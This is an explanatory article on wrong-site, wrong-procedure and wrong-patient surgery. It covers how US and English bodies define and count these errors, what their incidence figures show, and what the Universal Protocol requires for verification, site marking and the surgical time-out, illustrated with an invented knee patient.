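# Surgical Time-Outs, Site Marking and Checklists Against Wrong-Site and Wrong-Procedure Surgery

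## What is wrong-site surgery, and what is it measured against?

Wrong-site surgery is an invasive procedure on a part of the body other than the intended one. Hospitals and regulators usually group it with two related errors, performing an operation other than the one the patient agreed to and operating on the wrong person. All three are rare, and hospitals try to prevent them with a sequence of checks. Staff compare the documents before the patient reaches the operating table, someone marks the skin, and the team pauses just before the first cut for a "time-out" to agree aloud on what it is about to do. These checks follow two schemes, the Universal Protocol and the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist of 2008. The Joint Commission, the main private body that accredits US hospitals, has required the Universal Protocol since July 2004.

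Joan Pardoe, an invented patient, has torn cartilage in her left knee. Her surgeon proposes trimming the tear by keyhole surgery, in which a camera and fine instruments enter the joint through very small cuts. She agrees and signs a consent form.

If the surgeon puts the camera into Pardoe's right knee instead of her left, that is wrong-side surgery, or an error of laterality. "Wrong site" is a wider term that also covers the wrong place on the correct side, such as the ankle instead of the knee, or the neighbouring finger. In the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), wrong-side errors made up 56% of the wrong-site reports. Someone other than the surgeon can make the error. An anaesthetist may numb the leg before surgery by injecting around its nerves (a nerve block), and injecting Pardoe's right leg would be a wrong-site procedure even if the surgeon then operated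 correctly on her left knee. Nerve blocks and pain injections accounted for a third of the wrong-side reports in the review.

If Pardoe's problem were in her back instead of her knee, the surgeon could also operate at the wrong level. The bones of the spine look similar, so even a surgeon working in the midline, where there is no left or right to confuse, can open the disc above the intended one. This happened to Larry Kaplan, the patient in *Kaplan v. Mamelak* (2008), a California Courts of Appeal case. His consent form named the disc between the eighth and ninth thoracic vertebrae. The surgeon operated on the two discs above it, and missed the intended disc again in a second operation two months later.

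If Pardoe agreed only to have cartilage trimmed in her left knee and the surgeon rebuilds a ligament there, the leg and joint are correct but the procedure is wrong. If the running order changes at short notice and Pardoe goes into theatre in another woman's slot, the surgeon may perform that woman's operation on her. This is surgery on the wrong patient, even if it matches the other woman's consent form in every detail. If Pardoe has consented to a replacement joint because her left knee is badly worn, a surgeon who fits a right-knee component, or one of the wrong size, has placed the wrong implant.

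Official lists classify these errors differently, which affects comparisons of their counts. The Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum, a US non-profit that builds agreement on how to measure quality of care, group them all under one heading in *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026). NHS England's *Never Events list 2018* (2018) splits them up and leaves some out. It has no separate entry for a wrong procedure, though NHS England's *Never Events* figures for 2022–23 include "procedure not required" among the types of wrong site surgery.

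| Error | Joint Commission and National Quality Forum | NHS England |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side, or wrong place on the correct side | Wrong site | Wrong site surgery |
| Wrong spinal level | Wrong site, with an exception for some unexpected anatomy | Not on the list |
| Wrong procedure | Defined separately, same heading | No separate entry |
| Wrong patient | Defined separately, same heading | Part of wrong site surgery |
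| Wrong implant | Same heading | A separate Never Event |

### Consent as the standard of comparison

Every error in the table departs from what the patient agreed to. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum define wrong-site, wrong-procedure and wrong-patient errors in almost the same words, each as a procedure that is "not consistent with the correctly documented informed consent for that patient".

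Consent in this sense covers a named procedure at a named site. Pardoe agreed to one keyhole operation on one knee. Her consent did not cover the right knee, the ligament or the other woman's operation, and neither skill nor medical benefit changes that. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case of 1905, a surgeon due to operate on a woman's right ear found it less diseased than expected, decided that the left ear needed the operation instead, and operated on that ear. The operation was skilful and successful, but the patient sued because she had not consented to it.

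The law may treat an act the patient did not consent to as battery, meaning an unauthorised touching, or as negligence. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), the Minnesota Supreme Court classed the ear operation as battery if consent was indeed missing. In Kaplan's case, the California Court of Appeal left the choice to the judge or jury deciding the facts at trial, noting that courts in Iowa and Maine had reached opposite conclusions about similar spinal operations.

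The standard allows some exceptions. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum exclude emergencies in which nobody can obtain consent in time, and known complications such as injury to a neighbouring organ. They also exclude changes of plan when a surgeon finds unusual anatomy and a second operation would carry more risk than deciding without the patient.

The consent form records the patient's consent, although people in hospitals often use one word for both. *National Safety Standards for Invasive Procedures (NatSSIPs) 2* (2022), from the UK's Centre for Perioperative Care (CPOC), links the consent process to the checking of the procedure and insists that patients give consent rather than having it "taken". *Consent Supported Decision Making*, guidance from RCS England, the surgeons' professional body, treats a signed form as part of the evidence that a discussion happened, but not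 as a guide to its quality. A procedure outside the operating theatre may have only an entry in the notes instead of a dedicated form. Still, a team about to operate needs something fixed to compare its plan with, usually the signed form.

### Near misses, sentinel events and Never Events

A mistake becomes wrong-site surgery when the operation begins. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum count the operation as starting with the incision, the puncture or the insertion of an instrument, while NHS England counts it as starting when the patient's anatomy begins to be permanently altered. So if the surgeon cuts into Pardoe's right knee, sees healthy cartilage, closes the cuts and moves to the left knee, that is wrong-site surgery, even if the scars are small. If a nurse speaks up before the surgeon cuts, the mistake is a near miss, meaning an error caught before it reached the patient.

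The Joint Commission uses the term "sentinel event" for a serious patient safety event that calls for immediate investigation. To qualify, most events must reach a patient, must not stem mainly from the patient's illness, and must cause death, permanent harm or severe harm. But the Joint Commission counts wrong-site, wrong-procedure and wrong-patient operations whatever the outcome.

By January 2027 the Joint Commission will replace its own list with the Forum's, under which hospitals are asked to report and analyse these errors even when someone caught them in time. Jacobs (2026), a professor of surgery at the University of Connecticut, defends the change in *New Sentinel Event Reporting System Advances Surgical Learning, Practice Improvement*, arguing that a breakdown corrected before any harm still exposes a weakness worth understanding. Under the new rules, a mark on the wrong knee by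 itself counts only as a possible precursor to wrong-site surgery, but most people would call it a near miss if a nurse spotted it before the incision. Hospitals will probably differ on which wrong marks they count as near misses.

The NHS in England has its own category, the Never Event, for listed incidents that it regards as wholly preventable because strong protective barriers exist nationally and every provider should have put them in place. NHS England's *Never Events framework* consultation findings give one example of a strong barrier, a connector whose shape prevents a medicine from being given by the wrong route.

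Many safety specialists now dislike the phrase "never event". Devlin (2021), writing from the MDU, a body that defends doctors in legal claims, objected in *No more "never events"* that the word "never" reinforces ideas of blame and liability and distracts from learning. Aidan Fowler, the national director of patient safety, wrote in NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety* that people often take Never Events for the worst incidents, although most cause no long-term harm. Staff suffer as a result, and hospitals spend effort investigating incidents that fit the definition when they might learn more from others.

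The most damaging objection is that the word is not true of wrong-site surgery. Nothing in an ordinary operating theatre physically stops a surgeon from opening Pardoe's right knee. NHS England's *Appendix* to the consultation classes all the controls in the latest national standards as "administrative and behavioural", meaning that they depend on people doing the correct thing at the correct time. According to NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework*, wrong tooth extraction came off the Never Events list in April 2021 after reviewers judged the barriers too weak, partly because patients differ in how many teeth they have and where. Wrong-level spinal surgery is also off the list until there are robust national barriers against it.

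In the 2024 consultation, 66% of respondents called the Never Events framework unfit for purpose and 8% thought it effective. People chose whether to answer, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion across the NHS, but the margin is hard to dismiss. Some Never Events have become less common, which could be used to defend the label. For instance, far fewer patients now receive air by mistake when they need oxygen. NHS England says this success depended on effective barriers and not solely on the name. In the United States, Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026) report in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* that many experts prefer "serious, largely preventable events". They keep "never events" in their title because the literature is indexed under that phrase. NHS England requires hospitals to keep recording Never Events until it has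 a replacement.

### From the clinic to the incision

If the controls depend on people, the number of people who handle the instruction matters. Pardoe's surgeon decides in the clinic to operate on the left knee. People then have to copy the word "left" correctly many times before the operation, which may be weeks later.

The surgeon examines Pardoe face to face, so her left knee is on the surgeon's right. The surgeon dictates a letter afterwards, perhaps while also remembering several other knees from the same morning, and one wrong word in it can lead to surgery on the wrong knee. A booking clerk who has never met Pardoe then uses the letter to request theatre time. CPOC asks that this request include, at a minimum, her name, identification number, date of birth and gender, where she is coming from, and the planned procedure with its site and side. A clerk can complete all of these fields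 and still select "right" instead of "left" from a menu.

The consent form is a chance to catch a booking that names the wrong knee. The doctor can make a fresh record of the decision by asking Pardoe which knee hurts and looking at the scan. If the doctor copies the side from the booking instead, the form repeats any error, and a nervous patient may well sign without noticing one wrong word.

The theatre list, the running order for the day, comes from the booking too. Staff use it to set up the room, including which leg goes into the holder, and late changes to the order can put a patient in someone else's slot. The surgical site is then marked, and CPOC wants the mark to be an arrow in indelible ink. Someone who talks to Pardoe before drawing it can catch an earlier mistake, but someone who works from the list will copy that mistake onto her skin. Once she is asleep under the drapes, she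 can no longer object. A new error can still occur then if an assistant prepares her right leg instead of her left and the surgeon arrives and starts on the prepared knee.

Different types of error tend to arise at different points along this route. Bettis and colleagues attribute wrong-site events to failures of verification and marking, wrong-patient events to failures of identification, often outside the operating room, and wrong-procedure events to problems with consent, planning, communication and handover. A safeguard against one type of error may do little to prevent another.

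Whether a final check can catch an error also depends on when the error was made. If a patient needs surgery on the left knee and the assistant prepares the right leg by mistake, the form, the list and the arrow will still indicate the left. A team that compares the prepared knee with the form will see the mismatch and stop. But if the clinic letter named the right knee by mistake and everyone afterwards copied it, the form, the list, the arrow and the prepared knee will all match. An equally careful comparison will find nothing wrong, because the three records all came from the same letter and are not independent evidence of the correct side.

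A check can therefore show that what the team is about to do matches the record, but not that the record is correct. Confirming the record requires somebody to compare it with the patient, the scan or the examination, so errors in the record need separate safeguards.

The official definitions differ on whether surgery that follows mistaken paperwork counts as wrong-site surgery. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum measure an operation against *correctly* documented consent, so surgery on Pardoe's right knee would seem to count even when it matches a mistaken form. NHS England excludes from its Never Events wrong-site operations that result from incorrect referral letters or laboratory reports, and wrong implants that result from incorrect measurements. If the error had begun in a letter from Pardoe's family doctor, the same operation on the healthy knee would not be a Never Event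 in England.

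## How often does it happen, and is it becoming rarer?

Nobody knows how often wrong-site surgery happens. Calculating a rate requires reliable counts of both the errors and the operations in which one could have occurred, and neither England nor the United States has both. Reporting is voluntary for many US hospitals. Official lists differ on which errors to include, such as whether to count an operation that follows a mistaken referral letter. The main reporting systems also don't include how many operations took place. Bettis and colleagues conclude that no current US system combines national coverage, a count of procedures and enough clinical detail to investigate these events properly.

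Even two hospitals are hard to compare without a count of their operations. NHS England (2026) lists 12 Never Events of all kinds at Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust in the year to March 2026, and one at Airedale NHS Foundation Trust. Manchester is one of the largest hospital groups in the country and Airedale is small, so a patient cannot tell from these figures which is safer.

### Estimates of the rate

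Published estimates of wrong-site surgery range from 0.09 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 procedures, or from about one in 111,000 to one in 2,200, a fiftyfold difference. A hospital that performs 20,000 procedures a year would have one case every five or six years at the lower rate and nine cases a year at the higher one. With estimates this far apart, a surgeon could not give a patient a useful number for the risk of an operation on the wrong knee.

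The lower figure is the median estimate from a systematic review, cited by Bettis and colleagues, of studies published after the Universal Protocol took effect. The same review's estimate for surgical items left inside patients was 1.32 per 10,000, roughly fifteen times as high. The review's estimates varied widely with the procedure and the source of the data.

Some of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. Suppose a group of hospitals performs 100,000 operations in a year, 40,000 of them on paired body parts, and surgeons operate on the wrong side five times. The rate is 0.5 per 10,000 if a researcher divides by all operations, and 1.25 per 10,000 if the researcher divides only by those where a wrong side was possible. Both rates are correct. The number of errors counted also varies, since a researcher can include or leave out errors involving nerve blocks, teeth and spinal levels.

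The figure Americans quote most often, 40 wrong-site operations a week, is also an estimate. Joint Commission officials produced it around 2011 by scaling up data from individual states to the whole country. It amounts to about 2,080 a year, or one in 24,000 procedures (0.4 per 10,000) if the United States performs 50 million a year, a round number used for illustration. On the same assumption, the published range gives anywhere from nine cases a week to more than 430. So 40 a week is plausible, but no better established than a figure several times larger or smaller.

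### The Joint Commission's counts

The Joint Commission counts wrong-site surgery and related errors together as "wrong surgery". Its counts appear to rise from 2020 to 2024, with one interruption.

| Year | Wrong surgery | Patient falls | All sentinel event reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 173 | 809 |
| 2021 | 118 | 483 | 1,208 |
| 2022 | 89 | 692 | 1,440 |
| 2023 | 112 | 672 | 1,411 |
| 2024 | 127 | 776 | 1,575 |

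The trend in the table depends on the measure used. Reports of wrong surgery rose by 35% between 2020 and 2024, but their share of all reports dropped from 11.6% to 8.1%. The total grew mostly because hospitals reported many more patient falls. Excluding falls, the share hardly changed, going from 14.8% to 15.9%. The Joint Commission warns that, because reporting is voluntary, "no conclusions should be drawn" about how frequent these events are or how they change over time.

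The source of the reports has changed as well. In 2013 the Joint Commission learned of 285 of its 933 sentinel events from someone other than the hospital, compared with only 15 of 1,575 in 2024. The counts now depend almost entirely on how willing hospitals are to report their own events, so a hospital that starts reporting more of them will look more dangerous.

A review of the 2025 data does not seem to have appeared yet, and Bettis and colleagues still used the 2024 counts in August 2026. In 2024, 68% of wrong-surgery reports concerned the wrong site, 12% the wrong patient, 11% the wrong procedure and 9% the wrong implant. Procedures on the wrong tooth made up 14% of the wrong-site reports. Urological procedures, such as placing a stent, made up 13% of the wrong-side reports. Nine reports involved the wrong level, seven of them in spinal surgery. Most of the wrong implants were lenses.

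No patient died as a result of these errors, but 51% of the reports described severe temporary harm and 36% severe permanent harm. That total is surprisingly high, given that the Joint Commission counts these errors whatever the outcome. According to a press report on English hospitals, reposted by Newswav as *Removing both ovaries and operating on wrong patient*, 7% of wrong-site cases caused serious harm. The two systems may grade harm differently, but the gap is also what one would expect if US hospitals mostly volunteer reports of cases that went badly and leave out less harmful errors, such as an injection in the wrong shoulder.

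Other evidence also suggests that the Joint Commission hears of only a fraction of cases. In 2011 it noted alongside its figures that reports were "only a small proportion of actual events", a note reproduced in Becker's ASC's *Top 10 Most Frequently Reviewed Sentinel Event Categories*. A Dallas Morning News investigation supports this. It found at least 200 reported never events a year in Texas hospitals, and the true number is probably higher, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered* (2026). In 2024 the Joint Commission received 246 reports of wrong surgery and of objects left inside patients from the whole country, and Texas has less than a tenth of the national population. The comparison is rough because the Texas figure may include other kinds of event.

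### England's counts

Hospitals in England recorded 403 Never Events from April 2025 to March 2026, and 166 of them were wrong site surgery. These NHS England figures are provisional. The table compares them with the figures for 2022/23, the latest year with a final report.

| Type of wrong site surgery | 2022/23, final | 2025/26, provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side/site procedure | 38 | 40 |
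| Wrong site block | 41 | 38 |
| Injection to wrong side/site | 27 | 30 |
| Wrong skin lesion removed or biopsied | 37 | 22 |
| Procedure intended for another patient | 18 | 17 |
| Procedure not required (2022/23) or not part of the surgical plan (2025/26) | 4 | 8 |
| Incision to wrong side/site | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong procedure | 4 | 4 |
| Removal of an organ or structure that the plan was to conserve | 4 | 1 |
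| **Total** | **178** | **166** |

Of the 166 cases of wrong site surgery in 2025/26, 90 involved injections, nerve blocks or skin lesions. Hospitals classed only six as an incision to the wrong side or site, although some of the 40 "wrong side/site procedures" may also have been incisions. Many of these errors therefore happen during short procedures that do not need a full surgical team, and some happen outside an operating theatre.

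The total fell by 12 between the two years, with skin lesion cases falling by 15 and all other cases rising by three. The skin lesion count looks erratic once the year in between is included. McCurry's *Provisional summary of Never Events*, a solicitor's account of NHS England's provisional figures for 2023/24, lists 179 wrong-site cases, 52 of them skin lesions. Without skin lesions, the totals for the three years are 141, 127 and 144.

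Chance alone could produce changes of this size. If errors happened independently and at a constant rate, a yearly count of about 170 would typically vary by about 13 either way. A real rise or fall of 10% would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance by comparing two years.

Newspapers have reported larger changes. The article reposted by Newswav counted 661 operations on the wrong patient or body part in English hospitals between 2020 and 2025, and described a rise of 46%. That rise starts from a year when hospitals cancelled many operations because of the pandemic, so an increase in surgery could explain much of it. The Independent's *New data lifts lid on extent of NHS surgical mistakes* reported 46 operations on the wrong body part in 2024/25, among more than 400 Never Events. The official totals for wrong site surgery in other recent years are more than three times as high, so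 the 46 probably covers just one of the types in the table. Comparing it with NHS England's 179 for the year before would wrongly suggest a large fall.

England records about ten times as many of these errors per head as the United States. Adding the 50 wrong implants of 2025/26 to the 166 wrong-site cases gives 216, while the Joint Commission counted 127 in a country with about six times as many people. The English count is higher even though it leaves out wrong teeth and wrong spinal levels, which the Joint Commission includes. More complete reporting in England is a more likely explanation than English teams making ten times as many errors per head.

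The provisional figures may still change, because hospitals often report a Never Event before they have finished investigating it. Of the 416 incidents they reported for 2025/26, 13 did not appear to meet the definition. According to NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events* (2023), the organisation that pays for the care discusses such cases with the hospital and either adds detail or removes the label. This can take years. NHS England drew the data for its final 2022/23 report in September 2025, and its *Patient safety data 2023-24* still labels the 2023/24 figures provisional, so a final version for 2025/26 may be some way off. NHS England's *Patient safety data*, an index of its publications, lists the Never Events figures as "management information", a lower category than official statistics.

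### US malpractice payments

The longest recent series comes from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a US record of malpractice payments made on behalf of named practitioners. Each report has one or two codes for what the patient alleged, and four of the available codes roughly match the surgical never events.

Bettis and colleagues used the February 2026 edition to collect all 15,196 physician reports with at least one of the four codes. They measured trends only from 2004 to 2025 because the reporting form changed in 2004. They also checked whether these reports had become a smaller share of all physicians' malpractice payments, which matters because payments of every kind became less common over the period.

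| Allegation code | Reports in the file | Yearly fall in number, 2004–2025 | Yearly fall in the odds that a payment report has this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322, retained foreign body | 7,646 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 330, wrong body part | 3,499 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 333, wrong patient | 93 | 5.8% | 3.6%, but consistent with no fall |
| 334, wrong procedure or treatment | 3,983 | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Any of the four | 15,196 | 4.1% | 1.6% |

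The number of reports fell for all four codes. Together they made up 3.98% of physicians' payment reports in 2004 and 3.05% in 2025, so the general decline in malpractice payments cannot be the whole explanation. It does explain most of the fall for wrong-site surgery. "Wrong body part" reports fell by 3.6% a year, or more than half over the 21 years, but the odds that a payment report carried that code fell by only 0.9% a year, or about a sixth. The pooled figures are a poor guide here because half of the reports concern objects left inside patients, which hospitals try to prevent by counting sponges and instruments.

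The fall also seems to have stopped. Reports with any of the four codes dropped from 235 in 2019 to 189 in 2021, then climbed to 254 in 2025. Physicians' payment reports in general dipped and recovered over the same years, so the pandemic probably caused much of this. But the four codes' share rose slightly, from 2.72% in 2019 to 3.05% in 2025. The typical report arrives three years after the event, and one in twenty takes eight years or more, so the 2025 figure mostly reflects operations from around 2022 or earlier.

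Bettis and colleagues stress that these figures don't measure how often the errors happen. An error enters the data bank only if the patient complains and somebody pays. If Pardoe's surgeon opened the wrong knee and Pardoe accepted an apology, the data bank would have no record of it. It would also have no record if she sued and the hospital paid in its own name without naming the surgeon. Such payments may have become more common as surgeons left private practice to work for hospitals. The share of US physicians in private practice fell from 60.1% in 2012 to 42.2% in 2024. Reports could therefore decline even if surgeons made just as many errors, and the public file lacks the data needed to test this.

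Changes in state law affected which patients sued and what they could win. A single error can also generate several reports, for instance when two practitioners share the blame. The codes are also loose, and "wrong procedure or treatment" includes treatment unrelated to surgery. Since 2004, 15.0% of all reports with that code involved a death, compared with 5.8% of those that the data bank classes as related to surgery. The decline was still 3.6% a year when the whole analysis was limited to surgical reports, so the loose codes do not explain the trend.

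### Is it becoming rarer?

The evidence does not show a clear fall or a clear rise. The strongest evidence for a fall is the malpractice series from 2004 to 2019, but it is weak for wrong-site surgery in particular, because most of the decline in those reports matches the general decline in malpractice payments. A modest improvement over those years is still possible. Since 2020, England's counts have been about level, and the Joint Commission's counts cannot be used to establish a trend.

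Changes in how Never Events are counted will make trends over the next few years harder to interpret. English hospitals can now report Never Events directly to a newer national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, as well as to the old one. For April to June 2026, NHS England (2026) combined the two, removed 14 duplicates and counted 93 Never Events, of which 44 were wrong site surgery. The old system had 102 Never Events for the same three months of 2025 but only 64 that met the definition in 2026, so anyone looking only at that system would think that Never Events had fallen by more than a third.

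In the United States, what is counted will change on 1 January 2027, when the Joint Commission switches to the National Quality Forum's list. The list has 28 events, according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the Joint Commission will keep three of its own about violence against staff. The new rules also cover wrong-site errors caught in time, so a count previously limited to completed errors will include some near misses.

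The new list also applies in every care setting, from hospitals to surgeons' offices. This could matter a good deal because more than 80% of US operations are now outpatient, according to a figure Jacobs cites. Free-standing outpatient centres and similar ambulatory settings sent the Joint Commission only 37 sentinel event reports in 2024, about 14 of them for wrong surgery. If more of these centres start reporting, the count will rise even if their surgeons make no more mistakes.

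How much it rises will depend on what hospitals report. Jacobs writes that they "must" evaluate and report wrong-site surgery under the new rules, but the National Quality Forum states that reporting to the Joint Commission will remain voluntary. Some hospitals must by law report to their state instead. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia have laws, regulations or policies on reporting these events, and state rules take precedence where they differ from the new list.

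Even a large set of reports may reveal little about whether harm is becoming rarer. Pennsylvania's hospitals and surgical centres filed 326,672 safety reports of all kinds in 2025, 3.6% more than in 2024, while reports of the most serious harm fell by 5.8%. The state can also calculate reports per 1,000 patient days or per 1,000 surgical visits. Yet *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) cautions that apparent changes from one year to the next may come from differences in reporting.

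## What does the Universal Protocol require before an incision?

The Universal Protocol has three steps: verification, site marking and the time-out. The Joint Commission sets a few minimum requirements for each step and lets the hospital decide much of the rest, including when staff do the verification and what the team says in the time-out.

### From "Sign Your Site" to a national rule

Orthopaedic surgeons led the early efforts, probably because they operate so often on paired limbs. In 1994 the Canadian Orthopaedic Association recommended marking the incision site with a permanent marker. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons reviewed ten years of malpractice claims, polled its members and in 1998 started its "Sign Your Site" campaign. The North American Spine Society followed with "Sign, Mark and X-ray", which added a marker visible on X-ray so that the surgeon could confirm the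 level of the spine as well as the side.

These campaigns were voluntary, and many surgeons ignored them. AHRQ's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US government's agency for healthcare research, cites a survey by Meinberg and Stern in which nearly half of surgeons had changed their routine before operations because of Sign Your Site. The Joint Commission published alerts on wrong-site surgery in August 1998 and December 2001. In January 2003 it set two national goals for accredited hospitals, which together called for two patient identifiers, a check of the documents, a site mark and a time-out.

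The Joint Commission then set out to combine these measures in a single protocol. On 9 May 2003 more than 50 people attended a summit on wrong-site surgery. *Wrong Site Surgery Summit Plans Universal Protocol* (2003), in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, reports that attendees wanted several overlapping checks and agreed that the procedure should not take place without verification. The Joint Commission approved the protocol that July, and it took effect on 1 July 2004 for accredited hospitals, outpatient centres and surgeons' offices. Shortly before that date, the Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, said it was still hearing of five to eight new cases a month, according to *ACEP endorses rules for avoiding wrong sites*.

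Reports kept coming after 2004, and a second summit in 2007 led to a revised version, which took effect on 1 January 2009 according to the archived web page of the Joint Commission's *Universal Protocol*. One dispute was over who should mark the site. The 2003 guidance, *Implementation Expectations for the Universal Protocol*, had assigned this to the person performing the procedure. At the 2007 summit, the Joint Commission came under pressure to insist that the surgeon do it, but declined. In Relias Media's *Joint Commission revises universal protocol, clarifies who marks site*, the commission's chief patient safety officer, Peter Angood, said hospitals needed some flexibility to use operating time efficiently, train junior doctors and let members of a group practice cover for one another.

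There is a good case for the stricter rule, that the surgeon must make the mark. The surgeon then has to see the patient awake and will recognise the mark later. If a colleague makes it, the surgeon relies on that colleague's reading of the notes. But the rule could delay the next patient whenever the surgeon is still busy with the last one, and people may not keep following a rule they find impractical.

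### The text in force since January 2026

For US hospitals, the protocol is now part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The protocol requires verification (NPG.01.06.01), site marking (NPG.01.06.02) and a time-out (NPG.01.06.03). All three belong to the first of the 14 goals, which is that the correct patient receives the correct care at the correct time.

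The new chapter replaced the National Patient Safety Goals when the Joint Commission rewrote its entire hospital manual and removed about 48% of the numbered requirements. It contains the rules that go beyond the federal conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients.

The Universal Protocol barely changed in this revision. A table in the Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) traces each old requirement to its new place. It includes all 12 numbered elements of the protocol, four word for word and eight with small edits, such as changing "Conduct a time-out" to "The hospital conducts a time-out". In *Accreditation 360* (2025), the transcript of a Joint Commission webinar for hospitals, the presenter says, "Our universal protocol requirements remain the same." The trade magazine OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) also reported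 no new requirements in the chapter.

The explanations around the requirements did change, however. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2024), the edition for 2025, included an introduction and several statements of rationale alongside the 12 elements. The 2026 requirements for hospitals omit both. Outpatient centres follow the same 12 elements, but the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025) for ambulatory care keep the old explanations and numbering.

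### Verifying before the procedure

A hospital must have a process to verify the correct procedure, patient and site, and must involve the patient when possible. It must also draw up a standard list of items that must be available, and staff must use the list consistently. The list must include relevant documents, such as the medical history, the signed consent form and the assessments by the nurse and the anaesthetist. It must also include test results, labelled and properly displayed, and any blood products, implants, devices or special equipment.

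On the morning of Joan Pardoe's operation, a nurse asks for her name and date of birth and compares them with her wristband and notes. A separate rule requires hospitals to use at least two identifiers, and a room number does not count. The nurse then asks Pardoe which knee the surgeon will operate on and what the procedure is. Her answer, the consent form and the scan all indicate the left knee, but the theatre booking lists the right knee. The nurse rings the surgeon, who has the booking corrected before anyone sets up the room.

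Pre-procedure verification is the only one of the three steps that requires staff to gather the records and look at them together, and the only one that has to cover scans, implants and equipment. If Pardoe were having a knee replacement, the surgeon could mark the correct knee, the team could complete the time-out without a fault, and the surgeon could still fit a component made for the other knee, because neither marking nor the time-out has to include the implant.

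Mark Mayo, who oversaw a company's outpatient surgery centres in Chicago, described to Relias Media how such an error can affect several patients. A team had all the lenses ready for a day of eye operations when one patient cancelled. Someone used that patient's lens for the next patient without verifying who the patient was, and everyone who followed also received the wrong lens. This could happen even if the surgeon operated on the correct eye every time.

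The requirement is less clear about what staff should compare. It does not single out a reference document against which to check the planned procedure. The list includes the consent form, the history and the assessments, and the element covering it requires staff to verify that these items are available. A nurse could tick every item even if the consent form named the left knee and the scan showed the right.

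The original 2003 *Universal Protocol For Preventing Wrong Site, Wrong Procedure, Wrong Person Surgery* was more explicit in requiring staff to review the documents and check that they agreed with each other, with the patient's expectations and with the team's understanding of the plan. A hospital that wants to use its list to find conflicts as well as gaps would do well to copy that requirement into its policy.

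Hospitals also choose when to verify and who does it. The 2003 guidance listed several times to verify, including when staff schedule the operation, when the patient is admitted, whenever responsibility passes to another caregiver, and before the patient leaves the preparation area. The 2025 edition offered a similar list as "possibilities". The 2026 requirement has no list, so as written a hospital could meet it with one check on admission. That check would miss any error made later, for example when someone changes the order of the day's operations.

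Some organisations require more than the minimum. In 2004, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, added two steps, according to AHRQ. Staff had to make sure the consent form was properly completed and used, and two members of the surgical team had to review the patient's information and images before the operation.

### Marking the site

Each hospital decides which procedures need a mark, but it must at least require one when the procedure could be performed in more than one place and choosing the wrong place would affect quality or safety. Pardoe's knee clearly qualifies. For spinal operations, staff mark the general region on the skin, and the surgeon may use imaging during the operation to find the exact vertebra. The hospital also needs a written alternative process for patients who refuse a mark and for sites where marking is impractical, such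 as teeth.

The person who makes the mark must be a licensed practitioner who is ultimately accountable for the procedure and will be present for it. In limited circumstances this practitioner may delegate the task to one of two kinds of colleague:

- a doctor in postgraduate training, under the supervision of the practitioner performing the procedure;
- an advanced practice nurse or physician assistant who works under a formal agreement with the practitioner.

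Anyone delegated to mark the surgical site must be familiar with the patient and present for the procedure. The hospital's leaders define the limited circumstances in which marking may be delegated, and may decide that there are none.

Pardoe's surgeon could therefore ask a trainee to mark her knee if the trainee knows her and will be in theatre. The surgeon could not ask a trainee whose shift ends before the operation, an ordinary ward nurse, or a practice partner who sees Pardoe that morning and then leaves for another hospital. The current wording is stricter than the outcome of the 2007 dispute might suggest. Angood's reasons for flexibility included training and colleagues covering for one another, and the wording accommodates the first well but leaves little room for the second.

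Patients do not reliably mark the surgical site themselves. AHRQ cites a study in which DiGiovanni and colleagues told patients to write "no" on the foot or ankle not due for surgery, and only 60% marked it correctly. The Joint Commission wants the practitioner to make the mark with the patient involved, if possible, which in practice means marking before sedation.

At Pardoe's bedside, the surgeon asks her to point to the painful knee and writes initials on the left one, close to where the cuts will be. The mark must be at or near the site and durable enough to stay visible after staff clean the skin and place the drapes. Initials halfway up her thigh might disappear under a drape. A sticker cannot be the only mark.

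The mark must also be unambiguous, and the hospital must use the same method throughout. The Joint Commission's requirements do not prescribe a symbol. The 2003 guidance suggested initials, the word "YES" or a line showing the planned incision, and warned that an "X" may be ambiguous because it could mean "cut here" or "not this one". Different hospitals may use different marks, so a nurse who changes jobs may have to learn a new one.

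Marking the skin can identify the surgical site when the written description is ambiguous. Suppose a patient has two moles a few centimetres apart on the left forearm, and only one is to be removed. The consent form may describe it only as a mole on the left forearm. Staff could verify every document and agree on the wording, and the surgeon could still remove the wrong mole. Ink beside the correct one prevents this, provided the person who marked it knew which mole was meant.

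The mark on Pardoe's left knee records which knee she confirmed, since she will be asleep in theatre. If an assistant prepares her right leg, the surgeon will see that the initials are missing. But the mark does not show whether the plan is to trim cartilage or rebuild a ligament, and it does not identify her unless staff add her name.

### The time-out

The Universal Protocol requires the hospital to hold a time-out immediately before the surgeon makes the incision or starts the invasive procedure. A designated team member starts it, and everyone who will take an active part in the procedure from the beginning must join in, including the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the circulating nurse and the operating room technician. They must agree on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure.

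The circulating nurse calls for attention and the others stop what they are doing. The nurse reads Pardoe's name and date of birth from her wristband, then reads the operation and the side from the consent form. The surgeon finds the initials on the left knee and names the operation. The anaesthetist and the technician each confirm that this is what they expected. The exchange takes perhaps a minute, and the nurse records that it happened.

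*Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol* (Siddiqui, 2007) defines "active" communication as affirming, aloud or by some action, that the patient, procedure and site are correct. (JCAHO was the Joint Commission's acronym at the time.) By this definition, a technician who silently continues arranging instruments has not confirmed these details.

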